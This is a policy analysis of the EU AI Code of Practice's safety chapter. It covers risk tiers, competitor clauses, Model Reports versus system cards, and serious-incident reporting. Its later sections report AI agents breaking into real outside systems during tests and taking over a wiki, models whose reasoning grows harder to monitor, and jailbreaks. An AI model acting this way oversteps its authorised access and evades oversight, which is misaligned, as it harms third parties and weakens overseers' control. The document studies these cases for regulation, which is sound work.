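Harmful manipulation is a clearer problem. OpenAI sets out no tiers for it and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing a model beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which may become visible only when many accounts act together. But the Code does not allow a signatory to replace tiers with other criteria for this risk. Unless OpenAI has defined tiers in its unpublished framework, it does not meet Measure 4.1.

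The difficulty comes partly from how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Preparedness Framework includes a risk only if it is measurable. The Code instead names four risks and requires every signatory to find a way to measure them.

OpenAI may also need another tier for cyber offence. Its highest, Tier 3, closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI announced Astra had reached. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if Astra is at Tier 3, OpenAI needs to define a Tier 4. It would also need a higher tier for its required forecast.

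Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also has tiers, but its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on written arguments than on fixed tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy is unusually specific. AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic can calculate this figure, but it must still judge what normal progress would have been and how much of the increase came from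 automation.

The voluntary policy also differs from the Code in its final test, which is whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Measure 4.1 requires the risks to be acceptable and does not mention benefits. A model that could cure diseases but posed a substantial risk of catastrophe might therefore pass Anthropic's test and fail the Code's. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it did so in a Risk Report, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the same risk was acceptable.

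### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Several companies have reserved the right to consider competitors when deciding how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it lower its safeguards under certain conditions if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its policy, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

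This makes some sense. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm and may put the more careful company at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues cite this concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety.

But when several companies reason this way, each can use the others as an excuse. Suppose either of two unprotected models alone would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3%. Together they raise it to only 3.1%, because an attacker needs just one of them. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. So both keep their models on the market, and the chance of an attack stays about three times as high as it would be without either model.

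Fixed baselines avoid part of this problem. For its second tier of chemical and biological risk, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the example, both models would count as dangerous under a fixed baseline, whichever came first. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, by contrast, a competitor's release can make a model's contribution less unique. However, a fixed baseline only determines whether a model has reached a threshold. A company can still use a competitor clause to relax the safeguards that should follow.

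Commitment 4 contains no exception for competitors. A company could argue that the Code covers only risks "stemming from the model", and that harm people could cause with another model does not stem from its own. The Code also suggests that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market, so competitors are relevant to the analysis.

The argument is weak as a general excuse. The chapter makes exceptions based on other models for security measures and external testing, but Commitment 4 contains none, so a signatory should not assume that one exists. Accepting each of two dangerous models because the other exists would also defeat the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk.

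To rely on a competitor clause in the EU, a signatory would therefore have to show that its model's risk was acceptable even with weaker safeguards. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no competitor clause of its own.

Anthropic has changed its voluntary policy to make it harder to rely on such comparisons. If the comparisons play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. When the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such comparisons, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the decision more visible but do not limit how much risk Anthropic can accept.

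### Deciding to stop

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. Measure 4.2 calls for this kind of response when a signatory can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. The Measure applies to development as well as release, so a signatory cannot wait until a model is ready for release before acting. The slowdown also shows that a capability threshold can lead a company to hold back even if it has no numerical risk tolerance.

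Companies can also stop for reasons their frameworks do not cover. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even when its policy did not require it to. That freedom is useful in unexpected situations, but outsiders cannot know when Anthropic would use it. The Code requires signatories to stop once they find a risk unacceptable, although that finding depends on criteria they chose themselves.

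### Who should set the limits

A company that sets its own limits can make them too lenient. The requirement for an unreached tier does not prevent this, since a company can define a tier so extreme that no model will reach it for years, then allow every model below it with only modest safeguards. The main protection is that the company must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge the justification.

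Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, accepted that common limits would be more consistent but thought they were still hard to define for every risk because AI risk management is so new. He wanted future regulation to work towards explicit limits like those in aviation. Regulators can check an aviation limit against a long record of flights, but they have no comparable record for estimating how often AI-enabled catastrophes would happen.

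Stelling and colleagues' results offer some support for this view. Combining the companies' best scores gives 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for setting and measuring AI risk limits may not exist yet. The low scores could also mean that companies have not tried very hard, and they benefit from the belief that precise limits are impossible.

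Scientific uncertainty is a better argument against a common risk tolerance than against common tiers. The AI Office could ask every signatory to report how much its model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, without deciding how much help is acceptable. Companies would still set their own limits, but the AI Office could see which limits were more lenient.

Anthropic has argued for more outside control. In its voluntary policy, it warns that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk management, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results.

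## Model Reports and system cards

Commitment 7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) explaining why they decided that a model's risks are acceptable. Developers already published system cards or model cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Papadatos compared the two kinds of document in AI Frontiers soon after the Code came out and found that they overlap heavily. But a Model Report must also include a detailed argument that the company was right to release the model, which a system card can omit.

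### The contents of a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, specify five kinds of information:

- Model description: the signatory outlines the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions it sells or uses, explains how it intends the model to behave, and provides the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything.
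- Reasons for proceeding: the signatory justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.
- Assessment and mitigation: the signatory provides its risk models and estimates, all relevant test results, and its safeguards and their limitations. It also describes its security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.
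- External reports: the signatory includes any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and explains its choice of evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, it must show that one of the Code's exceptions applies.
- Changes in the risk landscape: the signatory reports developments that affect how risks should be managed, such as a new way of making models more capable, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

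Requiring companies to name the conditions under which their justification would fail makes that justification easier to test later. For example, a company that considers a model safe because only vetted laboratories can use its advanced biology functions would have to tell the AI Office that wider access would undermine this reasoning. If the company later opened those functions to everyone, it would have to revise the Model Report.

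The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model solved 20% of hacking tasks, an official can use the samples to see whether it failed the rest because it lacked the skill or because the test software broke. But if a software error spoiled one attempt in ten, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

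### Delivery and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require, so it cannot withhold trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep confidential information secret.

Under the Code, a company can deliver its Model Report to the AI Office on launch day, before officials have had time to read it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released.

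The company can also take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must then supply an interim report without delay, explaining why it is proceeding and describing any changes in the risk landscape. If it launched a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report would be due by 22 March. The AI Office would know at launch why the company considered the model safe, but might wait three weeks for the full test results.

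The signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. A serious incident, a new tool for the model or a better testing method could each be grounds. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it must do so within a "reasonable amount of time". The updated report must include a changelog, and the signatory must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming the update, unless it uses the 15-day delay.

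For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, the AI Office will learn more from the reports that accompany new models than from the six-monthly updates.

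### How system cards differ

| | Model Report | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office, in confidence | The public |
| Timing | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Usually at launch, though some have come weeks later |
| Content | Set by the Code | Largely the developer's choice |
| Updates | Required when the justification weakens, and generally every six months for the most capable models | Largely the developer's choice |
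| Justification for release | Required in detail | Not required by the Code |

System cards are no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and they can include the required information in a system card. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties are much less detailed than those in Commitment 7.

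Developers differ in how they update their model documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a changelog, dated two days after publication, that lists corrections to charts and test descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states only that the company's cards "may be updated from time-to-time". Neither practice meets the Code's expectation that developers reconsider their argument for keeping a model on the market when new evidence weakens it.

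Some cards do contain part of such an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying signs in its alignment. A signatory can use a similar comparison under the Code, but must show that it holds for each systemic risk. Comparing overall capability would not be enough, because a model can be weaker on average and still be better at hacking.

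A signatory could in principle use one document as both its Model Report and its system card, because the Code lets it deliver a Model Report through a public link. It would then have to publish everything the AI Office needs, including details that could help an attacker.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' abilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said the next day that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published the card on 16 April. It added a mention of external testing on 28 April but did not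 name the testers.

An AI governance expert called the card "meager", and Fortune noted that experts had made similar criticisms of Meta's Llama 4 card. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes a test in which the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse.

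These explanations would not excuse a signatory from sending a Model Report. Commitment 7 has no exception for experimental releases and applies to every model with systemic risk, not only a company's best. A signatory can cover several models in one report only if it cannot explain its risk management for one without referring to the others.

xAI broke its promise to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025. xAI (2025) published one on 20 August, about six weeks later and on the same date as its final framework. The card reported that Grok 4's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was below that of a human professional, according to third-party tests. It concluded that the model posed a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control.

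That conclusion depended partly on a system prompt that xAI said was in place "as of this writing", so readers could not tell from the card whether users in July had the same protection. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply when Grok 4 came out, but a Model Report on the same schedule as the card would have missed even the extended deadline by about three weeks.

xAI has since covered more in its cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, addresses all four of the risks that the Code names, including harmful manipulation.

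A system card can also be published on time but omit an important test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic focused its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on biological risks and ran no evaluations, internal or external, for chemical risk. A signatory to the Code could not omit chemical risk evaluations from a Model Report.

### Three cards from late 2026

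Developers now publish far more than Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September. In October, Google published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table uses the report because Google DeepMind puts its full results in safety reports and only summaries in model cards.

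The marks show which subjects each document covers, not how well it covers them. The marks for Google are based on the report's headings, and those for Anthropic on the review by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. "Present" means the document includes the main information specified in the Measure, and "partial" means it includes some of it.

| Model Report item | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
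|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | Partial: summary of training | Partial: behaviour compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Partial: training, as part of its safeguards |
| Reasons for proceeding | Partial: evaluations under its voluntary policy | Partial: the safeguards OpenAI relies on | Partial: a conclusion for each misuse risk, and assumptions about loss of control |
| Assessment and mitigation | Partial: biological, cyber and alignment risks, with safeguards | Partial: tests, safety training and monitoring | Partial: all four named risks, with safeguards |
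| External reports | Present: a report by METR | Unclear: human red-teaming, not necessarily independent | Partial: external testing for each misuse risk |
| Changes in the risk landscape | Partial: an update on alignment risk | Present: reasoning that is harder to monitor | Partial: progress in automating AI research |

No document clearly omits any of the five subjects, but the documents lack detail that the Code requires on each. For example, developers must give the AI Office an outline of a model's architecture and training data, but they often keep these secret from the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

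Companies also have good reasons to keep some material out of a public card. Random samples from a model's biological weapons test could contain the instructions that the safeguards are meant to block. The headings of Google's chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations" cover safety training, monitoring and trusted access, but not the protection of model weights. A Model Report must describe that protection, but a public description could help someone steal the weights.

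Leaving a full justification for release out of the public card is harder to excuse. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI initially blocked advanced uses such as creating exploits. Before the launch, OpenAI argued that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the earlier incident at Hugging Face, and that Astra's were even stronger. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the model's alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and added monitoring whenever customers use the model with tools. These reasons are relevant, but they do not show how much risk remains or why it is acceptable.

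Google's documents have a similar limitation. Google (2026) says in an update on its responsibility work that the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. For a Model Report, Google would have to explain how it reached its decision on Argon itself and give its risk estimates, however uncertain. In its safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain, and used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.

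Google announced Argon on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which described it as "rolling out soon". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the model's card 13 October, the same day as an accompanying safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The Code's deadline depends on when a model goes on the market, not when the company announces it, so the gap does not mean that Google was late.

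### Summaries published "as necessary"

Under Commitment 10, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections.

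Publication will often help to reduce risk, because outside researchers can find mistakes in a test and businesses that build products on a model need to know which safeguards they can rely on. But a company could read "necessary" narrowly and argue that the AI Office can assess the risk without the public's help. The Code lets the signatory decide first whether publication is necessary, although the AI Office could challenge that decision.

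The Code does not require developers to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model with frontier-level abilities. If Neon qualified, Google would not have to publish the summary but would still have to submit a Model Report to the AI Office.

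None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI appears to have labelled a public document as the summary of a Model Report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest published example of a summary under the Code, but it summarises a framework, not a Model Report. The title of Google's Argon report resembles the term "Model Report", though Google does not seem to have presented it as the required summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains risk judgements under both its voluntary policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it also serves a legal purpose.

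When a system card is not labelled as the summary required by Measure 10.2, outsiders cannot tell whether the company regards it as that summary or has decided that no summary is necessary. The missing label may not matter much otherwise, because the measure does not prescribe a title and many system cards already contain more than the high-level description it requires.

### What confidentiality hides

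Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can compare only system cards and summaries. A company may have run a test and reported it to the AI Office even if its card omits the test, and a detailed card does not prove that the company complied with the Code. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a company delivered its Model Report on time, used the 15-day delay, or received objections from the AI Office.

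Outsiders also cannot check whether a company gives the public and the regulator the same reasons for releasing a model. The company might emphasise strong test results in its system card and tell the AI Office that the release depends on a safeguard with known weaknesses. Both accounts could be accurate, but the public would not learn about those weaknesses from the card.

Even long system cards have left gaps in the reasoning behind companies' safety decisions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines whether cards by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind connect a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and an account of the remaining risk. When one of these steps is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how it reached its decision. The Code gives the AI Office, but not the public, the information needed to follow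 the reasoning. The AI Office still has difficulty comparing companies, since they may test the same risk in different ways.

### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena (2026) argued in November that access to company documents is necessary but not sufficient, because developers make many choices about what counts as safe or as adequate testing, and these can look like technical findings. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press) proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such choices. Each company would place its decisions in the taxonomy and state the principles behind them.

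According to the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, the model sometimes refused to help in tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming that Astra could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. OpenAI's method is cautious because it is more likely to overstate danger than to miss it, but a company using another method would report a lower score for the same behaviour.

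Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In a third example, Anthropic decided not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that safety then depends on companies' good faith and commercial incentives.

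The Code already covers more of this than the article suggests. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored each relevant test, which would include how it treated refusals. The Code lists a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to follow as an example of a change in the risk landscape. A signatory must also explain its choice of outside evaluators, although it need not explain why it turned down a particular institute.

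The taxonomy would still be useful because officials could use it to ask every company the same questions. For example, they could ask how each developer counts refusals and quickly see which developers differ from the rest. At present, they have to find each choice in a long document, where the company may have described it as a routine part of its method.

A list of choices would not improve the choices themselves. Martino Lena deliberately leaves the decisions to companies, since fixed standards could soon become outdated. A company could therefore give a vague principle for each decision and change nothing. The AI Office would also have to decide which choices belong on the list, and some, such as how to treat refusals, involve both technical questions and values.

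Outsiders would benefit less if the taxonomy were public but companies' answers stayed in confidential Model Reports. They would know which questions the AI Office asks but not how any company responds. Companies could safely publish many of their answers. For example, a company can disclose that it counts refusals as successes without helping anyone build a weapon, and readers would then know how to compare its scores with a competitor's.

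## Tracking and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code sets out what a company must do when its model is involved in serious harm. It adds deadlines and other details to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

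- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) points out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident relies on vague or undefined terms. For example, the Act does not specify how much damage to property is "serious".

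The Code's list of deadlines adds a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, a company could argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack also led to one of the four harms in the Act. That argument fits poorly with the Code's separate deadline for breaches and its instruction to interpret Measures in light of their purpose. But it could still matter in a dispute, because the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act.

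Three other kinds of event are easy to confuse with serious incidents:

- Security flaw: a researcher finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards against hacking, but nobody has used it to cause harm.
- Ordinary misuse: a customer uses the prompt to write a phishing email, which breaks the developer's rules but leads to none of the listed harms.
- Near miss: a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital's defences stop the attack. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

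The attack would be a serious incident if it shut down equipment and a patient died. Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself, but they must consider near misses when they identify risks and include any related pattern of near misses in a serious incident report.

A break-in at an AI company is also not necessarily a serious incident under the Code. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* describes an attack that spread through a widely used software library and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The attacker took a limited set of login credentials. The Code's deadlines depend on whether the signatory's model was involved, and in Sharma's account the attacker exploited ordinary software. The five-day deadline would have applied if the attacker had stolen model weights.

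### From the first signs to the final report

Signatories must start collecting information before an incident happens, because by the time they hear of one, they may have lost or overwritten the evidence. They must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also consider other methods the Code suggests, such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of online forums and known malware.

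The first report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can add its analysis of the root cause later, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must note in the report what it does not yet know. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

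The table gives the deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter.

| Event or document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | First report within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | First report within 5 days |
| Death of a person | First report within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | First report within 15 days |
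| Update on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks after the first report |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Retention of records | At least five years |

The first four deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. Signatories have twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack can still be spreading while the company investigates.

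If a company learns on 1 March 2027 that its model was involved in a serious breach, its first report is due by 6 March and its first update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm as far as possible and dealt with the related systemic risks.

### Harm in other companies' products

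A model's developer often cannot see the harm that people suffer through products others build on the model. For example, a user of a counselling app might be seriously harmed after following its advice. The app's maker may receive a complaint from the family, while the model's developer sees only the text passing through its servers.

The Code requires developers to report serious incidents only "to the best of their knowledge", and the deadlines start when they become aware of the model's involvement. It also requires them to tell users and businesses about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. If a developer sells its own products based on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

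This answer is fair to developers, but it may leave the AI Office without important information, because the app's maker does not have to use the reporting channel. A developer could require its customers to report incidents to it as a condition of using the model, and the Code's recitals mention agreements to share information, but Commitment 9 does not require such a condition. The reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, which also gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly, although the duty to check outside sources limits this.

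A separate duty in Article 73 of the Act could eventually help. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until at least December 2027, and many products built on general-purpose models are not high-risk.

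### What developers did before the Code

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Developers elsewhere decided for themselves what to disclose, and most of what they published was about misuse.

In February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups. That May, it described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, and said that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Neither report established that anyone had suffered serious harm. But in August 2025, a few weeks after the Code came out, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. A similar case today would probably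 be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

Bug bounties paid people for finding flaws but did not record harm or misuse. OpenAI's programme, launched in 2023, covered ordinary software vulnerabilities and excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects in 2024. Companies also monitored how people used their models. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. Such monitoring can reveal misuse, but it rarely shows what happened after the conversation ended.

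In some frameworks, developers promised to inform governments when a model showed dangerous capabilities, rather than when it caused harm. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's standard level of protection. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. xAI's promise to alert law enforcement in emergencies, which it later made optional, came closer to covering actual incidents.

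Developers therefore had several ways to detect problems before the Code. The Code's larger change is requiring signatories to connect the problems they detect to actual harm and report it to a regulator by a deadline.

### The 2026 frameworks and California's deadlines

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company responds to incidents. According to OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, its Frontier Governance Framework also covers incident response. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting cases of "misalignment" faster, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI uses the term for models that take actions nobody intended.

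Both companies must also follow California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The two sets of rules differ in scope and deadlines.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
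| Cyberattack that injures nobody | 5 days, if the breach is serious | Usually not covered |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls | Covered only if it leads to a listed harm or breach | Covered if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Later reports | Required until a final report | Developers may amend their first report |

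The Code covers more kinds of harm than California's SB 53 and usually requires faster reports. SB 53 sets a shorter deadline when lives are in immediate danger and, unlike the Code, can require a report about a deceptive model before anyone has suffered harm. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which the Code does not require for models that never reach the market.

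### Did Anthropic's test incidents count?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

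The table compares what Anthropic and news reports have disclosed with each part of the definition.

| Element | Was it met? |
|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Yes. The models were working with software tools and took actions that nobody had authorised. |
| Direct or indirect link to the result | Yes. The models carried out the intrusions themselves. |
| Death or serious harm to health | Apparently not. |
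| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Apparently not. |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Possibly, for example if a model accessed the personal data of people in the EU. |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, unless the intrusions caused lasting damage. |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code only | Probably. The models gained unauthorised access to several organisations. |

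It is unclear when property damage counts as serious harm, because the Commission's draft guidance on serious harm covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). The draft considers how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025), but it is only a rough guide here.

The incidents therefore fit the Code's wording better than the Act's. If they were serious breaches, Anthropic had five days to report each one after learning of its models' involvement. It must have known by the day it disclosed an incident, so the deadline for any incident disclosed on 30 July was 4 August at the latest. If the only harm was to property or fundamental rights, the deadline was 14 August at the latest.

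It is less clear whether the Act applied to these tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies when a model escapes a test environment meant to contain it. The exemption makes most sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, which these did not, although a company could say that it never intended a real-world test.

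The Act's preamble also supports a wider duty, since ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* covers cases in which "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Commitment 9 also applies throughout a model's life. The case for an exemption is weaker still for a model already on sale. Anthropic identified Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, in one of the four cases. If that test took place after the model went on the EU market, Anthropic could not rely on an exemption for models awaiting release.

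A signatory would have done better to report the intrusions. Filing a report would not have meant admitting a breach of the law, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting events of this kind.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI had three similar cases that year, and they show how much depends on a company's own judgement of what is serious.

| Case | Who uncovered it | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
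|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Yes |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | Independent security researchers | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |

Hugging Face first knew only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agent until OpenAI came forward. Under the Code, OpenAI's reporting deadline ran from when OpenAI linked its model to the attack, not from when Hugging Face discovered the attack.

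Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. One difficulty is that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the attack.

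OpenAI disputed that the RubyGems case was serious. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have misbehaved without causing reportable harm. Even if the researchers are right, the case may have been only a near miss if the attempt failed. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

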